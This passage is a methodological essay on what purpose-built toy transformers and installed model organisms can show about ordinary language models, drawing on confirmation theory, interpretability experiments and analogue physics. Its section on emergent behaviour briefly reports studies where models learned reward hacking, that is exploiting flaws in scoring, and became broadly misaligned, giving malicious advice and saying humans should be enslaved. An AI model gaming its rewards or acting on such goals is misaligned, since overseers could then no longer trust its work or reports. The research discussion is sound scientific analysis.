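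The rise from 0.15 to 0.25 comes entirely from ruling out the possibility that L is false. The probability of G given L was 0.25 before the build and is still 0.25 afterwards. The build therefore leaves us just as uncertain whether ordinary training produces a mechanism that transformers can learn.

Gemes, in *Carnap-Confirmation, Content-Cutting, & Real Confirmation*, gives an example of the same thing. Learning that Ken is in Sydney makes it more probable that Ken is in Sydney and the moon is blue, but it is no reason to think that the moon is blue. Gemes reserves the term "real confirmation" for evidence that raises the probability of every part of what a hypothesis asserts. By that standard, a successful build confirms L but not G. A theorem by Roche and Shogenji, in *Dwindling Confirmation*, shows that if evidence supports a hypothesis only by supporting an intermediate one, it confirms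 the hypothesis less than the intermediate one. In the earlier example, a successful build raised the probability of L by 40 percentage points and that of G by 10.

Papers often leave it unclear which of the two they are claiming. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) proposes a checklist for research on pretrained models that would require researchers to specify which claim they are making. A paper makes only an existence claim if it reports that at least one model behaved in a specific way at one specific time. It makes a general claim if it attributes a capacity or trait to a set of models. A title such as *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* can be read either way, and a reader who takes it to mean G will greatly overestimate what the regression experiments prove.

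### Can a build do better than this?

A trained network, unlike a hand-written one, can fail to show the mechanism, and some did. Akyürek's deeper transformers came closest to ridge regression and least squares, not to gradient descent. But the risk of failure makes success more informative about G only if the risk is greater when G is false. Suppose that half of all builds fail because of a badly chosen learning rate, even when L is true. Success is then rarer by the same factor whether G is true or false, so with P(L) = 0.6 it still raises the probability of G from 0.15 to 0.25. Failure becomes weaker evidence against G, lowering its probability only from 0.15 to 0.11.

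Researchers often don't train for the mechanism itself, as with the fractal that Shai and colleagues found. Because such a result is surprising, P(L) was lower beforehand, and the bound lets success raise the probability of G more. But the team chose data that require tracking belief states to predict well. G is true only if natural text also requires this and models don't learn an easier method instead, and the experiment tested neither condition.

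Sometimes the main doubt was whether the mechanism is possible, as in the first row of the table, where success raises G from 0.15 to 0.75. Before von Oswald's and Akyürek's teams published, a reader could reasonably have doubted that a transformer can run a learning algorithm while its weights stay fixed, and their results should have changed that reader's mind. But 0.75 is also the probability this reader already gave to G assuming L is true, and such a high figure needs its own justification. For induction heads, the justification was that ordinary training rewards copying. The case for gradient descent on a small linear model is weaker. Researchers can also settle the doubt about possibility only once, so later builds are weaker evidence.

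Success across many different builds is harder to dismiss, because the assumption behind the bound may not hold. If a mechanism keeps appearing when researchers change the architecture, the data and the competing demands on the network, gradient descent may tend to find it. That would make G more probable even for someone already certain of L. Suppose, for illustration, that each new build succeeds with probability 0.9 if G is true, and 0.6 if L is true but G is false. Each success then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and five independent successes have a combined ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which is slightly higher than the ratio from the test on an unmodified model.

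The calculation holds only if the five successes are independent. If all five networks are tiny, use synthetic data and have only one thing to learn, these shared features may explain every success, and the five together provide little more evidence than one. Varying the features that separate toy networks from real ones is more useful. Trott compared models trained from different random starting points and found that attention to the immediately preceding token begins earlier in training, rises more steeply and peaks higher in larger models. Such a trend gives some reason to expect the same behaviour in a model larger than any in the sample, and much more reason than five successes at one small size would.

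### Failed builds that nobody reports

The figure of 7.6 also holds only if the five successes were the only builds. A small network that doesn't learn the expected mechanism looks like a mistake in the set-up, so researchers would naturally change the width, the learning rate or the task and try again. The failed attempt may never appear in the paper.

A few unreported failures can reverse the conclusion. In the illustration, a build fails with probability 0.1 if G is true and 0.4 if L is true but G is false, so each failure divides the odds on G by four. Five successes alone would look like strong evidence for G, but one failure lowers the combined ratio to 1.9, and a second lowers it to 0.47, which favours the rival by about two to one.

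Selection also makes a single build less reliable. *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* (Mayo, 2014) discusses the statistical version of this problem. If researchers test 20 independent factors at the usual 5% threshold and none of the correlations is real, they will still find at least one significant correlation about 64% of the time.

Suppose that, when L is false, each attempt to build the network has a one in ten chance of producing a pattern that the researchers mistake for the mechanism. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one such mistake is 65%. If P(L) = 0.6 and success is certain when L is true, then by the formula the reported success raises the probability of G to only 0.17 instead of 0.25. Readers can make this correction only if they know how many attempts the researchers made.

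Searching through designs is a legitimate way to establish L, because L requires only one genuine success. If the final measurement is sound, it doesn't matter how many networks failed first. But the published success alone can mislead readers about how readily transformers learn the mechanism, because judging that requires counting the failures too.

Deciding in advance what counts as success would help with part of this. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studies a two-layer transformer and the small pretrained model Pythia-70m, set its numerical thresholds before the analysis. It credits this choice for three of its most useful results, including a negative answer to one of its own conjectures, because the thresholds "made failures sharp instead of negotiable". *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites Leavitt and Morcos's complaint that some explanations of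 networks only redescribe behaviour and never risk refutation, and adds that many current mechanistic interpretations still fall short.

Although thresholds stop researchers from weakening a claim after it has failed, researchers can still choose a network that is almost certain to pass. A purpose-built network can pass a very strict test of L without making G much more probable.

### Prediction, accommodation and severe tests

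Philosophers of science have long debated a similar problem. They distinguish prediction, where a theory implies evidence that played no part in its construction, from accommodation, where someone built the theory to fit the evidence. Many think accommodated evidence supports a theory less. Philosophers often base the distinction on use-novelty. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, defines evidence as use-novel for a theory if the scientist did not use knowledge of it to construct the theory.

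With a purpose-built network, researchers start with a theory and shape the evidence, rather than shaping a theory to fit existing evidence. A simple rule of use-novelty doesn't discount evidence for being shaped in this way. Under that rule, the fractal in the network built by Shai's team would count in full, because the team didn't use it to arrive at their theory.

Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, defends accommodation in a way that is closer to the present case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) summarises the argument that someone is less likely to have manipulated or fabricated data to agree with a hypothesis if the data were accommodated. Building a network openly is honest, but it gives the theorist control over the evidence similar to that of someone who manipulates or fabricates data.

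#### Overfitting

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) suggests that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting (fitting the noise in the data as well as the pattern). In the paper's example, Penny forms a theory from part of the data and successfully predicts the rest, while Annie forms hers from all of it. If the two theories are the same, or if both can be scored for fit and simplicity, it doesn't matter that Penny predicted some of the data. Her success matters when nobody can inspect the theories or the methods, because it is then a sign that she didn't overfit.

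The score they use is the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a theory gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. It applies directly to some work on built networks. To describe their five-layer network as a form of gradient descent, von Oswald's team tuned ten parameters to its behaviour, which is accommodation in the ordinary sense. To score as well as a one-parameter description of the same network, theirs would have to make the data about 8,100 times (*e*⁹) as probable.

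Hitchcock and Sober's remedy helps much less with G. Von Oswald's team tested their single-layer network on 10,000 new problems, which guards very well against overfitting. But the new problems came from the same source as the training problems. Success on them shows that the description will hold for more regression problems, but it could still be false of language models, which are trained on text.

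#### Severity

Mayo argues that the severity of the test matters, not the novelty of the evidence. In her view, a result is good evidence for a hypothesis if it fits the hypothesis and would be very unlikely to fit so well if the hypothesis were false.

Her example is a dent in her 1976 Camaro. She searched near the scene for a car whose tail fin matched the dent, found one, and the police had its driver back into her car. The fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. She had used the dent to form the hypothesis that this car was responsible, so the dent wasn't use-novel. It was still excellent evidence, because such a match would be very unlikely if another car had done the damage. A result can also be use-novel without being a severe test of any hypothesis.

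On this view, a good purpose-built network is a severe test of L but a poor test of G. The network probably wouldn't show the mechanism if transformers couldn't learn it, but it could easily show the mechanism even if ordinary training never produced it. Mayo makes the same kind of distinction about the 1919 eclipse observations, which supported general relativity's prediction of how far the sun bends starlight. She says that even with reliable measurements, the theory passed a severe test of only that one part.

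Hitchcock and Sober objected that the severity requirement would condemn reliable measurement. Whatever an object weighs, a good scale produces a hypothesis about its weight that fits the reading, so a good fit seems guaranteed. Mayo (2008) replied that they had misread the criterion. In her later paper, she explains that it applies to one fixed hypothesis at a time. For example, if an object doesn't weigh three ounces, a good scale is unlikely to read three ounces.

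Researchers design these networks to pass the test. This is harmless when the hypothesis is that this particular network learned the mechanism, provided the measurement would have revealed a failure to learn it. It is a problem when the hypothesis is G, because nothing in the experiment would have shown G to be false if it were.

*Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a post on Mayo's blog, rejects the law of likelihood as a general account of evidence. The law compares hypotheses in pairs, so the result depends heavily on which rival is chosen. A successful build strongly favours G over the claim that no transformer can learn the mechanism, but it may not favour G at all over the claim that ordinary training produces something else, though transformers can learn the mechanism. Mayo requires a test to probe every way a hypothesis could be false. The calculation with P(G) and P(L)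 does this by comparing G with everything that would make G false, so the evidence is weak on both approaches.

The two approaches differ on what a build contributes as evidence. The probability calculation gives G a small increase, from 0.15 to 0.25. Mayo's account assigns no probabilities to hypotheses, and under it G hasn't passed a severe test. The approaches also differ on repeated attempts. If a team reports every failed build, someone who follows the law of likelihood can multiply the likelihood ratios and ignore the team's reasons for stopping. For Mayo, a policy of continuing until something works changes how often the procedure would mislead, so it matters even when every failure is reported. When failures go unreported, both approaches require a correction. Unreported failures are the more pressing problem in this field, and the philosophical disagreement doesn't affect that problem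 much.

#### Support that reaches the general theory

Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, separates two kinds of confirmation. He uses the example of a nineteenth-century physicist who accepts that light is a wave but doesn't know the wavelength of light from a sodium arc. She shines the light through two slits and measures the distance *X* from the central bright fringe to the next one. If *d* is the distance between the slits and *D* the distance to the screen, the wavelength is

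$$\lambda=\frac{dX}{\sqrt{X^2+D^2}}$$

If a physicist uses interference fringes to calculate the wavelength of light, the wave theory with that wavelength is bound to fit those fringes. The measurement is a conclusive reason for someone who already accepts the wave theory to accept this version of it, but it gives a sceptic no reason to believe that light is a wave. Worrall compares this to creationists who explain fossils by saying that God put fossil-like patterns in the rocks. The fossils give creationists a reason to accept this version of creationism, but they aren't evidence for creationism itself.

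A purpose-built network provides support that is conditional in much the same way. It can show readers what form the solution takes only if they already believe that predicting text poses the same problem as the synthetic task. It gives them no reason to believe this, because the researchers chose the task themselves.

Worrall and Mayo disagree about what to call such cases. Worrall denies that fitting a parameter is a test at all, and he thinks Mayo would have to say that the wavelength hypothesis passed a severe test. They could still agree that a successful build doesn't establish G.

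Worrall also explains that evidence can support a general theory by following from the theory's central idea without special adjustments. For example, planets sometimes seem to move backwards, which follows almost directly from Copernicus's idea that the Earth orbits the sun and overtakes them. The fractal arguably supports a theory in this way, but only a theory about networks trained on hidden Markov models.

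The other way is to test an independent prediction. Once the physicist has calculated the light's wavelength from its two-slit pattern, her theory predicts the exact pattern that the same light makes through a single slit. That prediction could fail, so its success supports the wave theory. Researchers can use built networks in the same way. A regression network might settle details that the gradient-descent theory leaves open, such as how step size depends on the number of examples. The completed theory would then predict how an unmodified model's answers change as its prompt gets longer, and a rival theory might predict something else. If the model behaved as predicted, that would support the general claim in a way that no further regression network could.

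## How the way a network is built changes what is found inside it

Researchers can usually build the same behaviour into a network in several ways. If what they find inside depends on the method they chose, then a finding from one built network is a poor guide to an unmodified model, even one that behaves identically. Researchers can test this directly in model organisms by keeping the behaviour fixed and changing only the training that produced it.

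### Four ways to install a behaviour

Szablewski and colleagues compared four methods of making model organisms.

| Method | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Example conversations | Prompts paired with answers that show the behaviour |
| Synthetic documents | Invented news articles, advertisements and résumés with the behaviour woven in |
| Preference pairs | Two answers to each prompt, where only the preferred one shows the behaviour |
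| Integrated preference pairs | The original developers' preference data, with a small share of pairs altered or added to show the behaviour |

With conversations and documents, training raises the probability of the text it is given, much as pretraining does. Preference training compares two answers instead. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

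Here *x* is the prompt, *y*⁺ is the preferred answer and *y*⁻ is the rejected one. *π* is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and *π*₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model may drift from *π*₀. If the two answers differ only in a mention of submarines, much of what they share cancels out, so training is less likely to change anything else.

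Researchers can also mix unrelated text into any of this material, so that not every example shows the behaviour. In integrated training, they rerun one stage of the model's original training with slightly different data. This is the most realistic of the four methods, but researchers still choose the behaviour and put it in the data.

### The same behaviour at the same rate

Integrated training requires a model whose original training data are public. Szablewski's team used OLMo2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, and gave each copy one of three harmless quirks: a preference for Italian food, a habit of mentioning submarines, or eight false beliefs about baking cakes, such as that the oven should be at 450°F.

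Each quirk had seven model versions. One came from integrated training, and the other six came from training on conversations, documents or preference pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. Repeating the set on another small model, Gemma-3-1B, and retraining some models as checks brought the total to 61 models.

Before looking inside the models, the team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all versions showed a quirk about equally often. On 435 new prompts that should trigger the quirk, nearly all versions showed it at a rate within six percentage points of the integrated model's. For Italian food, the integrated model and the model trained on unmixed documents both showed the preference on 11.5% of prompts. The integrated model had been trained on 378,301 preference pairs, about 1.2% of them altered, and the other on 224 documents.

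The team then applied four interpretability tools, mainly to the difference between each organism's activations and those of the model it came from. The logit lens converts this difference into word probabilities using the model's own output matrix. The Jacobian lens does the same after correcting for how later layers would transform the vector. Steering adds the difference to the model's activations while it generates text, and a second language model guesses the quirk from that text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain language, and a second model guesses the quirk from these descriptions.

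The table gives logit-lens readings for five of the OLMo submarine models. Each reading is the total probability of submarine-related tokens among the 100 most probable, averaged over positions in the text. Layer 15 is the last layer.

| Training method | Military prompts answered with submarines | Reading at layer 14 | Reading at layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference pairs | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
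| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Preference pairs, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Conversations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Conversations, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

At the last layer, the model trained on unmixed conversations has a reading twenty times that of the integrated model, although it mentions submarines slightly less often. One layer earlier, the same model has the lowest reading of the five, about a thirtieth of that of the model trained on unmixed preference pairs. Someone who studied only one of these models at one layer could conclude that the quirk is plainly visible in the activations or that it is almost absent.

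No training method produced the most readable models in every comparison. Integrated training usually scored lowest or second lowest with activation oracles and steering, but not with the logit lens for Italian food. Switching to Gemma changed some of the rankings, as did changing the source of the training data. Submarine models trained on wholly generated examples were generally harder to read than those trained on adapted examples, though both showed the behaviour at similar rates. The main comparison leaves out sparse autoencoders because only one of the twelve models tested with them scored above the noise.

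Chance variation in training probably doesn't explain the spread, because the scores barely changed when the team retrained the cake models on the same data in two other orders. This evidence is limited, though, because the tools could hardly read the cake quirk, and scores near zero have little room to vary.

Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 models by distillation, in which a student model is trained on the answers of a teacher that already has the quirk. Some teachers were the trained organisms, and others were ordinary models with the quirk written into their prompt. Each student started from the other base model, and the team again matched behaviour rates. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in students of trained teachers, against 41.1% in the trained organisms. One possible explanation, they suggest, is that material written to install a quirk has an unnatural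 style, which the organism learns along with the quirk, whereas a student is trained only on its teacher's ordinary answers. If that is right, part of what the tools detected in the original organisms was the style of the training material rather than the quirk.

### Traces of narrow training

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) had already reported marks of this kind in a study of 33 organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. Although the texts were unrelated to the organism's training, 20% to 80% of the top words decoded from the average difference were related to it. A GPT-5-based agent identified the general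 subject of the training for 91% of organisms when it had these results and could ask the models five questions, compared with 39% when it had fifty questions but not the results.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, whatever the text. To test this, they reset the organism's activations to the original model's values along the direction of the average difference, *δ*, and left everything else alone:

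$$\tilde h=P\,h^{\text{original}}+(I-P)\,h^{\text{organism}},\qquad P=\frac{\delta\delta^{\top}}{\|\delta\|^{2}}$$

Replacing the direction made all three tested models worse at predicting their training documents, so the direction had been helping with those predictions. Two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse, but replacing other directions harmed it about as much.

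The same method found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. If researchers use such model organisms to study how language models store false beliefs, for example, a clear "baking" direction in one of them may only show how a model responds to training on 40,000 documents about one subject.

Minder's team found that mixing in unrelated web text greatly weakened the traces, even with only one web text for every ten training documents. Szablewski's team got less consistent results. In eight comparisons on OLMo using activation oracles, mixing made the quirk harder to read in two, easier in two, and no different in any meaningful way in four. The most likely reason for the difference is that Szablewski's team retuned the training until the quirk was equally strong, while Minder's team kept the number of training documents fixed as they added web text. In the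 Minder experiments, training with added web text also instilled the false facts less strongly, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B, so part of the effect on the traces may have come from weaker behaviour. The two teams also mixed in different data, and about 36% of the dataset that Szablewski's team added to conversations and preference pairs consisted of duplicates.

Training method also matters in much larger models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) installed 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, training some models on conversations and others on documents. An auditing agent identified the behaviour more often in the models trained on documents. In one part of the collection, tools that use activations raised the agent's success rate on document-trained models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made almost no difference on conversation-trained ones. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't match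 how strongly each model showed its behaviour, so stronger behaviour in the document-trained models could account for some of the gap.

### Damage that a behaviour rate doesn't show

Model organisms that match on one behaviour can still differ greatly in everything else they do. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two of Szablewski's cake models that gave false baking facts at the same rate. On ordinary questions, one answered normally, while the other got stuck repeating itself.

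Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), an informal research note, reports similar damage in three public collections of organisms. Most kept their scores on a general knowledge test, but they followed instructions less well and had less coherent preferences than their original models. Some also reproduced their training material without being asked. Sheshadri's team had trained some models on documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4, made by a company called Nexus. Of 18,584 completions from 14-billion-parameter versions of these models, 15.2% mentioned one of the two names. In a sample of 300 such completions, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt.

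Replies to the note disputed some of this. Arcadia Alignment had found that one model used its reasoning section correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. One of the model's makers replied that they had deliberately trained it without reasoning, which probably explained the drop. Another commenter argued that we should expect a model trained to be poetic to follow precise instructions less well. But neither reply explains the leaked names. A model that developed the same behaviour in ordinary training would have no documents about PRISM-4 to leak, so any tool that succeeds by picking up such material would lose that advantage.

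Wang and colleagues propose three criteria for a realistic organism. It should show the behaviour when, and only when, the trigger is present. It should keep the original model's knowledge and conversational ability. Its reasoning and activations should also look natural. They measure the first by whether a judge can distinguish its written reasoning on maths problems from the original model's, and the second by how many words decoded from activation differences relate to the behaviour.

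Many existing organisms do poorly by these measures. The team examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. These models scored 85.7% of the original model's level for conversation but only 46.7% for natural reasoning. Retraining them with DPO recovered much of the loss.

They also trained their own organisms from Llama 3.1 8B, which showed biases about a patient's sex, age or race when answering medical questions. From these they drew three recommendations:

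- **Prefer DPO to training on example answers.** On a scale where the original model scores 1, DPO organisms kept 0.10 to 0.17 more of its medical accuracy.
- **Don't mix in chat data by default.** It made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. With one dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% in the original.
- **Average the organism's weights with the original's.** The new weights are (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*, where *W*₀ are the original weights and *W* the organism's. In one example, *q* = 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before, and medical accuracy moved back towards the original's.

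The advice on chat data conflicts with Minder's recommendation to mix in as much unrelated data as possible. Part of the reason is that the medical organisms had less need for mixing, since their activations already looked almost perfectly natural without it. The conflict also shows that added data can remove one artifact and introduce another.

These scores help predict how readable an organism is, but not always in the same direction. Across 19 of Szablewski's organisms, those with better general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens (a rank correlation of 0.76). Among the medical organisms, a Jacobian lens revealed more about racial bias in models with better medical accuracy (0.49), but less about gender bias in models that were better at conversation (−0.40). These are only correlations, and the training method could affect both the scores and readability. Still, they are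 evidence against the idea that realistic organisms are generally harder to read, which the low scores for integrated training might suggest.

Wang's team and Arcadia Alignment both warn that the scores are also easy to over-optimise. Most of them measure similarity to the original model, so averaging a model's weights with the original's is almost bound to improve them. Arcadia Alignment distinguishes realism of behaviour (the model otherwise acts like one a company might release) from realism of training (the trait could arise in a plausible development process). Averaging improves realism of behaviour but doesn't make the bias any more likely to have arisen by itself.

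### Whether a different reading means a different mechanism

Two models can represent a quirk in exactly the same way and still get very different readings, so the submarine table does not establish that five training methods produced five mechanisms.

Suppose that training makes the same change *s* to the activations of two models, but also makes an unrelated change *u* in one of them. The logit lens rescales the total difference to a standard length before converting it to probabilities. If *s* has length 4 and *u* has length 3 at right angles to it, the total has length 5, and rescaling leaves the quirk with four-fifths of its former strength. Say the lens gives "submarine" a score of 12 in the first model, so 9.6 in the second, and gives 100,000 other tokens a score of 0 in both. The probabilities of "submarine" are

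$$\frac{e^{12}}{e^{12}+100{,}000}\approx0.62,\qquad\frac{e^{9.6}}{e^{9.6}+100{,}000}\approx0.13$$

The reading falls by almost a factor of five, even though the model represents and uses the quirk in the same way as before. A similar effect may have lowered the readings for integrated training. That training started from the model before the whole preference stage, so the difference in activations also includes everything else the model learned during that stage.

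A single dilution of this kind couldn't reverse the order of two models between layers 14 and 15. The reversal suggests that training on conversations and training on preference pairs changed different parts of the network, but the readings alone can't rule out dilution that varies from layer to layer. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to find the components that produce the quirk in one model, then intervene on the same components in another to see whether the quirk disappears there too.

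The readings also depend heavily on having the original model for comparison. When Szablewski's team applied the logit lens to the unmixed-conversation model's activations without subtracting the original's, the reading fell from 0.687 to 0.000012. A naturally trained model usually has no counterpart that differs only in lacking the behaviour, so even a perfect result on the difference between two models would not show whether the same thing can be found in a single model.

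In *Believe It or Not* (2025), linear probes could distinguish most false facts installed with synthetic documents from statements the model already took to be true, but no probe succeeded for the most plausible ones. This is some evidence that a model can store an installed belief much as it stores others, although two beliefs can be linearly indistinguishable at one point in a network and still have different effects later.

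Model size is another limitation. Szablewski's team controlled behaviour most carefully, but they studied trivial quirks in models of about a billion parameters. They say that models of this size are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviours, such as deception. The studies of larger models lack this control. There is good evidence that construction affects what these tools detect, but nobody has measured how large the effect is for a serious behaviour in a large model.

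Even if different construction methods produce the same mechanism, differences in its readings make it harder to draw conclusions about unmodified models. A team usually publishes results from one or two methods. If another method could have given a reading twenty times higher or lower in a model that shows the behaviour equally often, we can't assume the published figure holds for a model that acquired the behaviour in ordinary training.

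### Installed and emergent behaviour

Most of the organisms discussed so far have installed behaviours. An emergent behaviour, which follows from a plausible change to training, is stronger evidence about ordinary training because it could easily have failed to appear. Suppose, for illustration, that installing a trait works 95% of the time whether or not ordinary training tends to produce it. Success then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence about that tendency. If researchers instead make one realistic change to training, the trait might appear with probability 0.4 if ordinary training tends to produce it and 0.1 if not. Both outcomes are then informative, since the trait's appearance has a likelihood ratio of 4 and its absence has a ratio of 0.6 to 0.9, or about 0.67.

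The same reasoning applies to mechanisms. Examples written to install a trait determine much of what the weights must learn, including the examples' style and subject. If the trait instead emerges from a realistic process, we at least know that this process can produce the mechanism behind it without anyone aiming for it.

How much this helps depends on how realistic the process was. In one well-known case, Betley and colleagues trained models only to write insecure code, and the models also gave malicious advice and claimed that humans should be enslaved. But the training data were very narrow. Cloud and Slocum (2025) point out in *Narrow finetuning is different* that the loss in such training doesn't cover most of a model's behaviour, so odd behaviour can develop that broader training would have prevented. Six of Minder's 33 organisms had this kind of emergent misalignment, and they too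 had readable traces of their training data. One reader replied to Cloud and Slocum that companies' post-training is also narrow, which is fair, but it is usually much less narrow than a single researcher's dataset.

In a more realistic example, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models in Anthropic's real coding environments. Models that learned to exploit flaws in the scoring, known as reward hacking, also became misaligned on unrelated tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reproduced some of this outside the company in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, however, reports a model that learned to reward hack but didn't become more broadly misaligned. Anthropic's pipeline also included synthetic documents, while the RL-only experiment, as its title indicates, did not.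 It is unclear whether those documents caused the difference. But a behaviour can evidently emerge under one plausible training process and not under another, so a single positive result shouldn't stand for ordinary training in general.

Some behaviours may never emerge in an experiment that researchers can afford to run, so researchers can study them only by installing them. In these cases, *Three types of model organism* recommends building several organisms by independent methods and trusting what they have in common. Szablewski's seven methods are not fully independent, since the conversations reuse the preferred answers from the preference pairs. This overlap would have made agreement between the models weaker evidence, but they disagreed, which is more striking given the shared data.

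## When evidence from a built network carries over

The term "model organism" comes from biology, where researchers study rats, mice and other animals to learn about humans. Many of these inferences succeed despite the differences between the species. Evidence from one system can therefore carry over to another if the differences between them don't affect the particular result.

### The extrapolator's circle

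The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses extrapolating results from one system to another in his book *Across the Boundaries*. Trott reviews the book with language models in mind in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. The simplest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Under this policy, extrapolation is easier to justify when researchers know less about the two systems, because they can name fewer differences between them.

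Researchers therefore need some positive reason to think the two systems work alike, which leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that rats are a good guide to how a chemical causes cancer in humans, researchers would apparently need to know already how it causes cancer in humans, which would make studying the rats unnecessary.

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the causal chain in the animal, then compare it with the human one only at stages where a difference is likely and would change the result. His main example is aflatoxins, compounds that caused cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins get cancer more often, but this is only a correlation, and a controlled trial would be unethical.

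Researchers instead compared how the three species process the compounds. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice detoxified the product very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rats, the product bound to DNA and led to a particular mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. They could therefore conclude that rats were the better model without tracing the whole process in a living person.

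Finding a doubtful stage of a mechanism in a language model is stronger evidence for the whole mechanism than finding a stage that was already likely to be there. Suppose a mechanism in a built network has four independent stages, and a language model has three of them with probability 0.95 each and the fourth with probability 0.3. The probability that it has the whole mechanism is 0.95³ × 0.3, or about 0.26. Finding the fourth stage in the language model raises this to 0.86, while finding one of the other three raises it only to 0.27.

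The theory that language models learn from a prompt by gradient descent includes a doubtful step of this kind. The layer that von Oswald's team wrote by hand takes each example's input and label in a single token, but ordinary text puts them in separate tokens. A language model that used this method would first have to combine each input with its label. Researchers could look for attention heads that do this without having to find the rest of the mechanism. Finding none would seriously weaken the theory, while finding some would support it only modestly, because such heads could have other uses.

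In one respect, the comparison with biology overstates how well findings from purpose-built networks carry over to ordinary ones. Rats were not bred to get cancer from aflatoxins, and the rat experiments could have turned out like the mouse experiments. Rats and humans also share ancestors, which is a general reason to expect them to share mechanisms. Two transformers share an architecture and a training algorithm, but what they compute also depends on their training data, which is often where a built network differs most from an ordinary one.

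Biologists face the circle because they can't experiment freely on humans, but anyone with a language model's weights can record every activation and intervene on any component. It is hard to know what to look for among billions of numbers, and a small network can help. Researchers used two-layer transformers to work out a precise description of induction heads, which they could then look for in much larger models.

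### Laboratory black holes

Physicists have a harder version of the problem. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes should give off radiation, but it would be far too weak to detect. In 1981, William Unruh pointed out that a fluid moving faster than sound traps sound waves much as a black hole traps light. Under certain conditions, the equations for the two cases have the same form. Jeff Steinhauer reported in 2016 that he had detected the sound version of Hawking radiation in an ultracold gas. Philosophers disagree about whether such a result is any reason to think real black holes radiate.

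In *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2017) argue that experiments on a fluid could be evidence about black holes. They require more than matching equations, since Newton's law of gravity and Coulomb's law of electric force have the same form although mass and charge are quite different. There must also be an argument that the effect doesn't depend on microscopic details, where a fluid and a black hole differ most, and experiments on several physically different analogues must support that argument. When they wrote, there were theoretical arguments of this kind but not yet the experiments.

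Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that this argument assumes what it sets out to prove. It assumes that the standard mathematical model of a black hole is accurate, and Hawking radiation follows from that model. Experiments on fluids can show that anything the model describes will radiate, but not that the model describes black holes.

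A later version of the argument uses probabilities. Let *X* be the claim that the effect is universal, so that it occurs in a broad class of systems whatever they are made of. Let *M* be the claim that the standard model is accurate for black holes, and *E* the results from the analogues. If the analogues bear on *M* only through *X*, then

$$P(M\mid E)=P(M\mid X)\,P(X\mid E)+P(M\mid\neg X)\,P(\neg X\mid E)$$

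Suppose *X* has a probability of 0.3, and *M* has a probability of 0.6 if *X* is true and 0.2 if it isn't. The probability of *M* is then 0.32 before any analogues are tested. Successful analogues raise the probability of *X*, and therefore of *M*, but no number of them can raise the probability of *M* above 0.6. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) reports this kind of limit in a more general calculation, and concludes that even an extraordinarily wide range of analogues would not be conclusive.

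Crowther and colleagues object to assuming that *X* bears on *M* at all, because that assumption already supposes that black holes may belong in the same class as the fluids. They compare it to observing thousands of conscious humans to learn whether the population of China as a whole is conscious. A dualist, who doubts that the right functional organisation is enough for consciousness, would say these observations don't address the question.

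The charge of circularity seems too strong against the probabilistic version, which supposes only that two systems might belong together, not that they do. But the objection is right that the experiments don't supply the ceiling of 0.6, which has to come from another source. Similarly, the bound *P*(*G*)/*P*(*L*) on what a successful build can show depends on probabilities that the build doesn't supply.

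In this case, a toy transformer corresponds to the fluid and an ordinary language model to the black hole. Dardashti and colleagues would want a reason to think that differences in size, vocabulary and training data don't affect the mechanism, as well as confirmation of the mechanism in networks that vary in these respects. A single regression network that matches gradient descent provides neither. Crowther and colleagues would say that the toy transformer shows what happens in networks that satisfy the theory's assumptions, but not whether a language model satisfies them.

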